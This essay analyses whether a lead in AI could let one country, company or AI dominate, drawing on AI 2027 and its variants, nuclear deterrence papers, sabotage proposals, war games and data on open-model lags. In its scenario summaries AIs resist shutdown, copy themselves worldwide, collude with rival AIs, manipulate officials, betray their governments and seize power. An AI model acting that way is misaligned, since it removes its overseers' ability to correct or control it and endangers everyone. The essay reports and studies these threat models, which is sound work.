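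In AI 2027, China stays in the race by merging its researchers and much of its computing power into one national project, led by DeepCent, and by stealing OpenBrain's current model in February 2027. By August, DeepCent is two months behind. However, AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster, so OpenBrain's lead grows every month by 15 months' worth of ordinary research. If DeepCent needs two months in August to reach OpenBrain's current level, and these speeds stay the same, it will need three and a half months in September. In the story the speeds do change, and in one ending DeepCent is three months behind by November.

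In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI goes from superhuman programmer in March to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 says the year's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. That whole range is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, and he left open whether one actor would dominate in that case.

### Who rules in each ending

In the AI 2027 scenario, a leaked memo reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its developers. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

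In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government, largely through skilful lobbying. China's AI has also acquired goals of its own. To avoid a war with each other, the two AIs arrange in 2029 to be replaced by a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Humans take this for a peace treaty. Consensus-1 "has no rival", according to the AI Futures Project, and kills almost everyone in 2030.

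This ending is unipolar, with Consensus-1 as a singleton, but neither the United States nor China wins the race. Two AIs share power until they merge in 2029, so the world is still multipolar in 2028. Together the two AIs could overpower humanity, but the story does not show that either could overpower the other without unacceptable losses.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to restrict Agent-4, and researchers soon find enough evidence to shut it down. They replace it with safer models that reason in readable English. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the President uses emergency powers to close the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent has about 10 percent. OpenBrain gradually pulls ahead again, and in April 2028 it has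 a superintelligence that follows its instructions.

China's AI then secretly betrays its government, agreeing to let the American AI do what it likes with Earth in return for a minority share of the resources in space. Another Consensus-1 enforces the bargain. By about 2030 a bloodless coup has removed the Chinese Communist Party, and countries are joining a world government under what the AI Futures Project calls "obvious U.S. control".

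This ending is also unipolar if countries are the actors, and *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* classifies it that way. Who rules within the United States is less clear. Ten to twenty executives and officials control the AIs, and the authors consider it plausible either that the group hands this power over to democratic institutions or that it keeps it indefinitely. In both cases, no combination of other countries can resist the United States. The Chinese AI's claim on space could make the outcome multipolar in the very long run, but only if Consensus-1 were unable to enforce the bargain on both parties.

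### Would the AIs keep their bargain?

Both endings depend on a deal between rival AIs, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubted would hold. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique on LessWrong, also finds the cooperation implausible because one AI is so much stronger than the other. *AI 2027* does propose a way to enforce the deal, in which each side gradually replaces its chips with new ones that can run only the jointly designed AI. If one side breaks the deal when 30 percent of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight that 30 percent as well as everything its opponent has.

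This works well between equals. If each side has 100 units of computing power and strength depends on nothing else, a side that defects at that stage has 70 units against 130. It works less well for a weaker party. Suppose the leader has *r* times as much computing power as its rival and has replaced a fraction *x* of it. The leader can still win by defecting if

*r* × (1 − *x*) > 1 + *r* × *x*

A leader with *r* times its rival's computing power can no longer profitably defect once the replaced share of its chips, *x*, reaches (*r* − 1) / 2*r*. A leader with twice its rival's computing power could profitably defect until a quarter of its chips had been replaced. OpenBrain, with its fivefold advantage in the slowdown ending, could do so until 40 percent of its chips had been replaced. In the story both countries replace their chips at the same rate, which leaves China exposed for the first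 months. A cautious rival would insist that the stronger side replace 40 percent of its chips first.

The mechanism also requires each side to verify the new AI's goals. The authors say nobody can do this today, but they expect it to become easy once researchers know how to give a superintelligence the goals they choose. If verification stays hard, the two AIs may have to remain wary rivals, or fight.

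### Computing power decides who leads

Many readers thought AI 2027 underestimated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that computing power matters more than talent, energy or algorithms. By its estimate, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent. The American share is split among many companies, so the leading one might have 15 to 20 percent of the world total in 2027. If China pooled most of its chips in one project, that project would have 10 percent. The AI Futures Project therefore expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028.

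AI 2027 considers it unlikely that China could make up the difference with more researchers. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, so it concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would have little effect. That seems too dismissive. If progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the same model implies that twice as many researchers would speed up progress by about 38 percent, and four times as many by about 90 percent. The first extra researchers would probably help even more than this, since computing power is not yet such a tight bottleneck. But part of the 25-fold gain comes from having better researchers, not just more of them, which lowers the estimate. AI 2027 also gives a stronger reason, which is that algorithmic secrets leak so easily that neither country can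 keep a large lead in them.

The essay gives no probabilities, but it identifies a condition under which its forecast would fail. If AI research takes off only in the 2030s, China may by then make its own advanced chips and would be in a strong position. The authors expected the American lead to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 under weak enforcement of American export controls, but thought it could last until 2035 or beyond under strict enforcement. This argument depends on when takeoff begins rather than how long it lasts. A one-year takeoff would favour the United States in 2027 but might involve two equals in 2034.

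### How likely is the story?

The main text of *AI 2027* gives no odds for either ending. The authors wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. They evidently considered the race more likely, but we can't tell by how much. When they published, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for superhuman programmers a year and a half later.

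A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is unlikely to come true exactly. If it had ten uncertain steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen would be about 11 percent. The probability that one actor dominates could be higher, since many other sequences of events could lead to that outcome.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of AI 2027 that tests its assumption about OpenBrain's lead, since several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. Here OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two American rivals, and its AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with China's AI, spreads copies of itself around the world and offers its services to dozens of governments.

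Although the lead is narrower, two of the American companies still merge, and the President then has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to the merged company. At the end, China's AI receives half of the resources in space, Agent-4 a quarter, and an American AI that serves human interests the remaining quarter. Another Consensus-1 enforces the division, while a US-led world government runs the Earth. If Consensus-1 can overrule all three AIs, the result is a singleton created by treaty, even though the resources are divided.

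This story changes both Agent-4's behaviour and the size of the lead, so readers can't tell which change produced the new ending. Its author also assumed that aligning AI would be somewhat easier and the American government somewhat more competent. He expects the course of events to depend more on the speed of takeoff than on its date. Kokotajlo commented that the sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty felt too fast and optimistic, and that the United States might simply have kept racing and "won everything".

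### AI 2040: slowing down to keep power divided

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a third scenario, *AI 2040*. It describes Plan A, which the authors recommend but explicitly say isn't a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and to check each other's compliance. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

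The plan is meant to prevent dominance by slowing progress, which gives other companies and countries time to catch up, and by opening up research, which gives them the methods. In Kokotajlo's earlier terms, the leader would have hardly any private ideas left, so it would lead mainly in computing power. He told Rodriguez that slower progress and openness together would naturally let others reach the frontier. He did not claim that slower progress alone would be enough. A leader that kept its methods secret for ten years might end up further ahead than one that raced for ten months.

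In this scenario, several companies in several countries have AI better than top human experts by the mid-2030s, and they pause at that level before going on to superintelligence in 2040. Even with this deliberate pause, the takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's sense, because the last stage takes about five years. It would not feel slow to people living through it, since the world economy grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and within a few years only 8 percent of Americans have paid work.

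The outcome is multipolar at least until 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and no global regulator can overrule the national governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another LessWrong critique, objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's computers but has almost no procedure for deciding which uses of those computers to allow. If so, the two governments would still have to settle who controls the first superintelligence, which is the most important question. They might build several, or one that answers to both and becomes a singleton.

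The authors gave a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it would happen, and Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it did (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). Together these imply a 4 to 17 percent chance of a deal that avoids catastrophe. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan. None of these figures is a probability that power stays divided, because a deal could avoid catastrophe and still leave one country in charge, and several countries could reach superintelligence at about the same time without a deal.

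### Does the best AI always improve fastest?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a rival that has fallen behind catches up. A more deterministic argument rests on the assumption that once AI has automated most AI research, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest. The leader's advantage would then only grow until it was decisive, and no rival could catch up. On this view, a race between superpowers can end in three ways: one country gains a decisive advantage over all others, humans permanently lose control to the AI, or a country that can see it is losing attacks first and starts a major war. Smaller countries could do little more than ally with a superpower and hope it wins, and afterwards they would have no protection against it.

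The premise doesn't guarantee that conclusion. If every leading AI doubles in capability each month, a project two months ahead has an AI that is four times as capable and gains four times as much each month. A year later, it is still four times as capable and two months ahead. Its lead grows by either measure only if its growth rate also rises, as in Bostrom's accelerating model.

To stay ahead, the leader must also keep using its best AI. OpenBrain's multiplier falls from 70 to 20 when it replaces Agent-4 with a safer model, and DeepCent catches up within about two months. OpenBrain regains the lead because it has five times as much computing power, not better AI. A less cautious developer would have kept its lead but might have lost control of its AI.

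If AI stops improving before it can automate research, the argument fails because a small early lead would not grow by itself. Access to the best AI would no longer decide the outcome on its own, and the outcome would be much harder to predict. Dominance would still be possible, since weaker AI could help one country neutralise another's nuclear weapons, let a few companies automate most of the economy, or be used to manipulate the public on a large scale.

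### One author's odds

*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* gives probabilities for how the race ends. Its author estimated what the leading project would try to achieve, and then how likely each attempt was to avoid an existential catastrophe.

| What the leading project attempts | Probability of the attempt | Probability that it avoids catastrophe | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
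| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | About 17 percent |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25 percent |

The remaining 58 percent is existential catastrophe, including 50 points from attempts at a unipolar outcome. The author thought that a country trying to dominate would rush, work in secret and neglect safety.

The 17 percent excludes takeovers by a single AI, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because the author counts those as catastrophes. The low figure therefore doesn't reflect a belief that power will stay divided. By the broader definition, the total probability of a unipolar outcome would range from 17 percent, if every catastrophe left several AIs in charge, to 75 percent, if every catastrophe left only one. Some of the multipolar cases are also ambiguous, since they include an international project that builds one superintelligence to serve all the nuclear powers, which Bostrom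 would probably call a singleton.

These are one person's estimates, given as round fractions, and he did not condition them on takeoff length. He put about a 50 percent chance on superintelligence by the end of 2031 and expected the balance of power to settle soon afterwards. When a reader commented that the post seemed to treat a human victory as the default, he replied that he considered an AI takeover the most likely outcome.

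### Which combinations of speed and concentration appear?

The scenarios so far mostly combine rapid progress with a few strong projects. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a broader set of five scenarios from the European research group Centre for Future Generations, includes one called Plateau, in which AI never reaches general intelligence. A shortage of training data slows progress, American investment stalls, and by 2027 developers concentrate on smaller, cheaper models that run on local machines. In one ending, "A bright winter", this shift gives many people access to AI they can trust. The name of the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", suggests that spreading AI widely need not make anyone safer.

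| Scenario | Pace | Leading projects at the start | Power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months | One American, with a Chinese rival close behind | Unipolar: one merged AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Thirteen months | The same | Unipolar: the United States |
| 2026 variant | Months, until a treaty halts progress | Three American companies within a month of one another, China six months behind | Probably unipolar: one AI enforces a three-way division |
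| *AI 2040* | About five years from expert-level AI to superintelligence | Several companies in several countries | Multipolar, at least until 2040 |
| Plateau | No general intelligence | Many small developers | Multipolar |

In these scenarios, faster progress comes with more concentration, but much of that connection comes from the writers' other assumptions. *AI 2040* combines slower progress with a treaty that forces companies to publish their research, and Plateau combines it with cheap models. Isolating the effect of speed would require scenarios that differ only in pace.

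The table also lacks two quite possible combinations. In one, takeoff lasts years and a single country still dominates. *Why America Wins* hints at this by describing strict export controls that preserve an American lead until 2035 or later, and Kokotajlo gave a single project a chance of at least 30 percent in a takeoff of one to ten years. In the other, takeoff is very fast and many actors keep up. That would require new methods to spread as quickly as developers find them, perhaps because every company buys its research AI from the same few suppliers.

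Similar endings in different scenarios are not independent evidence. While preparing its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. It also warned that its scenarios' positions relative to one another were only approximate.

### What happens when people play the race

Scenario writers decide what every character does, but in a tabletop exercise different people play the companies and governments, so the organisers can't choose the ending alone. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises, though its main text includes no tally of who won them. Kokotajlo says sudden upheavals followed by treaties happen quite often in his group's games.

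The longest-running series is probably Intelligence Rising. It usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects lessons the game's facilitators drew from four years of play. By then they had run 43 games and spent almost 200 hours on them.

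The "Day After AGI" exercises from RAND, an American research institute, cannot produce a winner because all the participants play senior US officials, who respond to a crisis and recommend a course of action to the President. The games can show how officials might react to a rival's lead, but not whether the rival would win.

Two of the AI Futures Project's games show how much the result depends on the setup. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the organisers gave those qualities to China and let everybody else behave as expected. China had much less influence over the other players than the United States would have had, and the AIs won easily. If the organisers had run the first game nine times and the second once, humans would probably have won about 90 percent of the games,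 but we couldn't use that figure to estimate which government is more likely to be competent.

The same problem affects any count of how often one actor dominates. Suppose one actor dominates 80 percent of games where the facilitator makes takeoff fast and 20 percent of games where the facilitator makes it slow. The table shows the totals for two invented series of 40 games.

| Fast games | Slow games | Games with a single winner | Share |
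|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 26 | 65 percent |
| 10 | 30 | 14 | 35 percent |

The totals differ only because the organisers chose a different mix of games. The conditional rates of 80 and 20 percent are more informative, but they still describe only the game. A facilitator often has to decide whether a cyberattack works or how much a theft speeds up research, and if she believes fast takeoffs favour the leader, her rulings will tend to confirm it. Four teams can't show what dozens of developers would do, and players who have one afternoon may gamble more than governments that expect to be around in ten years. In the AI Futures Project's games, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a list the designers wrote, so the designers partly determine how often AIs turn on people.

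The Intelligence Rising players are not a random sample of future leaders. About half of the games in the 2024 paper were unpaid and the rest were for paying clients, so the players were people with an interest in taking part. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If one actor had won 20 of 43 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for its chance of winning would run from roughly 32 to 61 percent, even if the games had been perfect copies of the real race.

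## Deterrence and sabotage: can a lead be decisive at any speed?

In *AI 2027*, whoever gets far enough ahead can overpower everyone else. Some specialists in nuclear strategy and international relations doubt that any lead in AI would be enough, because a country with nuclear weapons could still destroy an attacker's cities. Others think a large lead could be decisive but expect rivals to sabotage the leading project before it gets that far. Nearly all of these forecasts are expressed in words rather than numerical probabilities.

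### What a disarming attack would require

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025 that a nuclear power is hard to conquer or coerce if it can absorb an attack and still strike back. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy all the country's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the country launched.

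AI could help with each of these. It could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to look for submarines, or find truck-mounted missiles in satellite images faster than human analysts can. But radar hardly works through seawater, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Countries can also hide mobile launchers under netting or build decoys without good AI. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order a strike if the country no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

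Winter-Levy thinks an attacker would therefore need to be almost 100 percent certain of success. No government could get that certainty by testing the attack on the real target, because the test would look like the start of a war. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a summary of the interview, even if a first strike were 95 percent effective, the surviving 5 percent of weapons could do unacceptable damage. Ethical and political norms also held the United States back when it alone had nuclear weapons. Those norms are less reassuring if the attacker is an AI, since Bostrom gave several reasons why an AI might not share human restraint.

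If a country has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, ten will get through on average. The table shows how reliable the attacker would have to be to stop them all, assuming each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none get through |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 10 | About 1 in 29,000 |
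| 99 percent | 2 | 13 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 99.995 percent | 0.01 | 99 percent |

In practice, the warheads would not survive or fail independently. Suppose the attack is a single hack that has a 95 percent chance of disabling the whole arsenal and otherwise does nothing. On average, ten of the 200 warheads still get through, but there is a 95 percent chance that none do and a 5 percent chance that all do. A reckless leader might accept those odds. The argument from 95 percent effectiveness is much stronger against an attack that has to find many separate weapons than against one that exploits a shared weakness. Winter-Levy considered hacking the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, but added that nuclear powers use varied and redundant networks, which makes a shared weakness less likely.

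Strategists also disagree about whether being hit by ten warheads is as bad as being hit by 200. Winter-Levy said most academics think the difference hardly matters, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But American governments have long followed a policy of "damage limitation", which assumes that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that believes this could use an imperfect first-strike capability to make its threats more credible without launching a strike.

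### The RAND and Perry World House papers

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of papers on these questions, published in September 2025 as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In one paper, Fearon, whose theory of war Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had relied on, argued that both AGI and superintelligence are unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons.

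Fearon compared wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compared conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By this reasoning, a country that used AI to grow enormously rich still could not safely conquer a nuclear rival.

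He also tried to identify limits on what a superintelligence could do. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so Fearon doubted that an AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. Even if an AI invented a perfect missile shield, an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs. He conceded that he had no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons.

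Others have reached similar conclusions. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expected the military advantages of being first to be smaller than many people assume. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a forthcoming study in which Coates considers it unlikely that one country would gain a decisive strategic advantage by being the only one with powerful AI. But Coates's definition of such an advantage, unlike Bostrom's, requires the country to be able to keep its position indefinitely. By contrast, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible, and that such a strike might start and end a war between great powers within hours.

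Even if Fearon is right, nuclear weapons protect only the few countries that have them, and mainly against threats to their survival. North Korea can deter an invasion but has little say in what happens elsewhere. A leader in AI could leave every nuclear power alone and still control most of the world. Whether that outcome is unipolar depends on whether the nuclear powers' ability to destroy the leader's cities counts as a check on its power.

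### How speed can open a window

Winter-Levy thought it was crucial how fast AI progress gives one country an advantage compared with how fast other countries adapt. If they adapt too slowly, their weapons will at times be vulnerable. This resembles the race between attack and defence times in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, except that the defender also has to notice the threat.

Suppose a country writes software that finds a rival's mobile missile launchers in satellite images it already collects, and the software is ready after three months of testing. If the rival learns of it a year after testing begins and needs six more months to build decoys, its launchers are exposed for 15 months. A network of ocean sensors to track submarines might take five years to install. If the rival notices the work within a year and needs three more years to respond, its submarines are never exposed.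 An attacker also needs the rival's launchers, submarines and bombers to be exposed at the same time.

Faster research would make such windows more likely. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the usual pace. Winter-Levy had cited a specialist's view that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least 20 years, but at ten times the usual pace, 20 years of research would take two. The OpenAI paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not a forecast, and new sensors would still have to be deployed at sea.

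Winter-Levy also expected armed forces to need far longer than researchers, because they would have to test the technology, change their plans and rehearse. These steps would slow a government more than an AI that had already taken over those tasks. Lalwani accepted that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Their argument is therefore strong for slow takeoffs and fairly strong for takeoffs that last a few years, but they do not claim it holds at every speed.

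### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected rivals to act much earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they described "mutual assured AI malfunction", a stand-off named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which rivals would preventively sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that a state with sole access to superintelligence "would likely have the power to completely dominate its rivals". They thought the most plausible route to such power was AI research that no longer needed humans.

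So they largely agree with Bostrom about what an unhindered leader could do, and disagree with Fearon. If Fearon is right and every government knows it, rivals have little reason to risk a war over a data centre. In another of the RAND and Perry World House papers, Karl Mueller pointed out that political leaders will act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, which leaves four cases.

| | The rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack | They would not survive |
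|---|---|---|
| The rival trusts its weapons | No sabotage and no conquest | No sabotage, and the leader can disarm the rival |
| The rival doubts its weapons | Sabotage, perhaps war, over a false alarm | Sabotage, which may stop the leader in time |

A leader has the best chance of dominating a rival that is wrongly confident. This could happen if the leader improves its software secretly.

For sabotage to work, a rival has to see the project, reach it and have time to act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examined these conditions with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thought American companies probably could not keep Chinese spies out. But many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might have good information and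 still misjudge it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a further assumption, that rivals could recognise some level of progress at which it was still early enough to intervene.

Reaching the project is easier, at least for now, because most of the computing power is in a small number of large data centres. China could start with hacking and covert damage to power and fibre-optic cables, and escalate to missiles if that failed. The United States could respond by moving data centres underground or training its models across many sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. If resilience worked, it would also remove an obstacle to one country's dominance.

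How long a rival has to sabotage the leader depends on takeoff speed. Suppose the rival needs two months to recognise that a takeoff has begun, two to decide what to do and one to attack. If the takeoff lasts a year, it can strike with seven months to spare. If the takeoff lasts a week, it has to guess that one is coming and strike beforehand. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, it has plenty of time but may see no need to attack, because it can expect to copy the leader's methods. Delaney described the same trade-off between a takeoff so fast that it would take China by surprise and one so slow that it might never give the United States a decisive lead. Sabotage therefore does most to prevent dominance in a moderate takeoff, and very little in a fast one.

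Sabotage that sets the leader back six months would cancel a six-month lead but leave most of a two-year lead intact, so a saboteur facing the longer lead would have to keep attacking. If the sabotage put the saboteur ahead, the former leader would have the same reason to attack.

### Delaney's odds

Delaney gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both were true, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

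| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30 percent |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28 percent |
| China causes the delay and the United States carries on | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17 percent |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25 percent |

He described the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but by his own definitions that delay happens in both of the last two rows, which total 42 percent. None of the figures is a probability of dominance. The 30 percent includes futures in which American AI never gets far ahead, and even in the 28 percent, where China is afraid but ineffective, its nuclear weapons might still protect it. The estimates are also not conditional on takeoff speed, although Delaney thought takeoff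 would probably be slow enough for China to notice.

Other experts disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Mueller thought China might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy them, in which case spying would serve China better than sabotage. He did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that countries would need more than a few years to use it widely, so his analysis applies least to a fast takeoff.

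A leader might also persuade its rivals not to attack. Patell and Guest suggested that the United States could commit to not threatening other countries' survival, and that this might be enough if rivals were already unsure whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. They acknowledged that a promise made today might not bind a government that had become far more powerful, or a later president with different aims. If rivals believed the promise, war would be less likely, but the leader could also gain time to become powerful enough to break it.

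### Winning without a first strike

An AI that wants power may not need to defeat anyone's nuclear weapons. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI gains control mainly by becoming a trusted adviser. Fearon called it "fanciful" that an AI could make huge majorities believe whatever it wanted, and thought that more propaganda would mostly produce distrust. That is a reasonable forecast for mass opinion, but an AI adviser would need to persuade only a few officials, and Fearon offered no defence against one that could manipulate them reliably.

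Economic growth is another route to dominance. If the American economy grew tenfold while other economies stood still, its share of world output would rise from about a quarter to 77 percent. If it grew a hundredfold, its share would rise to 97 percent. Winter-Levy answered that the United States and South Korea together already have a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it give way on matters it cares about. This is good evidence that greater wealth does not let a country coerce a nuclear power, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons would stop a rival from growing, since a government would have to threaten a war that would destroy its own country to prevent a gradual loss of influence.

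*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers several of these routes. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. Besides growth and new weapons, it considers control of the world's information, loss of control over AI, and political effects. Its executive summary gives no probabilities and, like the verdicts in the RAND and Perry World House papers, does not distinguish between takeoffs of different lengths. Among other things, it advises American policymakers to study how they might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. If governments follow such advice, a lead will be harder to keep.

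Nuclear deterrence also would not stop a company from taking over its own country, a scenario Kokotajlo imagined. A government cannot threaten to bomb its own capital, and a company that captured the American government would control its weapons. Fearon cited work on how the head of an AI project, a president or a general could seize power with an AI workforce loyal to one person. Other nuclear powers could still deter the new rulers from attacking them.

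An AI that escaped human control would be even harder to deter. It might not care if cities were destroyed. Its enemies could bomb the power stations and data centres it would depend on, but it might have copies in many countries, including their own.

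## The spread of frontier AI since 2023 and what it did to the estimates

There is now a fair record of how long leads in AI last without sabotage, though nobody has yet had to defend one against it. Bostrom expected the front-runner in a technology race to be a few months to a few years ahead. Leads among AI companies have been near the short end of that range since 2023, and a few forecasters have changed their view of the race as a result.

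### First place keeps changing hands

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, that December, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus the following March, so rivals took nine months to a year to match GPT-4. These dates understate OpenAI's lead, because it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing it. During that time, outsiders could not know how far behind they were.

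The Second Thoughts essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI's lead as mostly unchallenged for three years after it launched ChatGPT. It says that by early 2026 nearly all insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, and that the contest between the two then became too close to call. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) says Google also led for a time before Anthropic did.

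OpenAI's early advantage evidently did not compound. This counts against forecasts in which the first company to get ahead keeps extending its lead, at least while people do most of the research. It is weaker evidence that many companies will stay competitive. In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, counted five American companies competing at the frontier (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). By 2026, according to Second Thoughts, only two were defining the course of AI.

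In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. R1 roughly equalled o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering and had first shown to the public four months earlier. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, R1 scored 79.8 percent on competition mathematics problems, against 79.2 for o1, and 49.2 percent on a test of repairing real software, against 48.9. OpenAI had not published o1's training method, but this secrecy protected its lead for only a few months.

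R1's achievement is easy to exaggerate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) remarks that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas open models from the summer of 2026 can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. DeepSeek had also matched only what OpenAI had released, and OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out.

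### A lag of months

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one index. It uses the index to work out how long ago the best closed models reached the current score of the best open-weight models. The table shows results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

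| What the tests measured | Date of result | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

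Short lags support multipolar forecasts because they limit how long a leader is the only one with a given capability. If open models match today's best model within ten months, a company that wants to use that model to overpower everyone has ten months to do it. Its rivals will still need enough computers to run the open models, and many of them don't have enough.

These measurements also show only how long ago the leaders passed the follower's current level, while a forecaster would rather know how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in June 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag measured then would still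 have been 3.4 months even if the open developers had needed two years to reach 60.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and ranked an OpenAI model second. Meta's Muse Wonder, released the month before, scored 44, though Meta has a stronger version that this score doesn't cover. The index may have changed since June, but if the scores are comparable, Meta, one of the world's richest companies, had released a model weaker than the one OpenAI had in the spring. Followers do catch up with the leaders, but a particular follower may not, even with a great deal of money.

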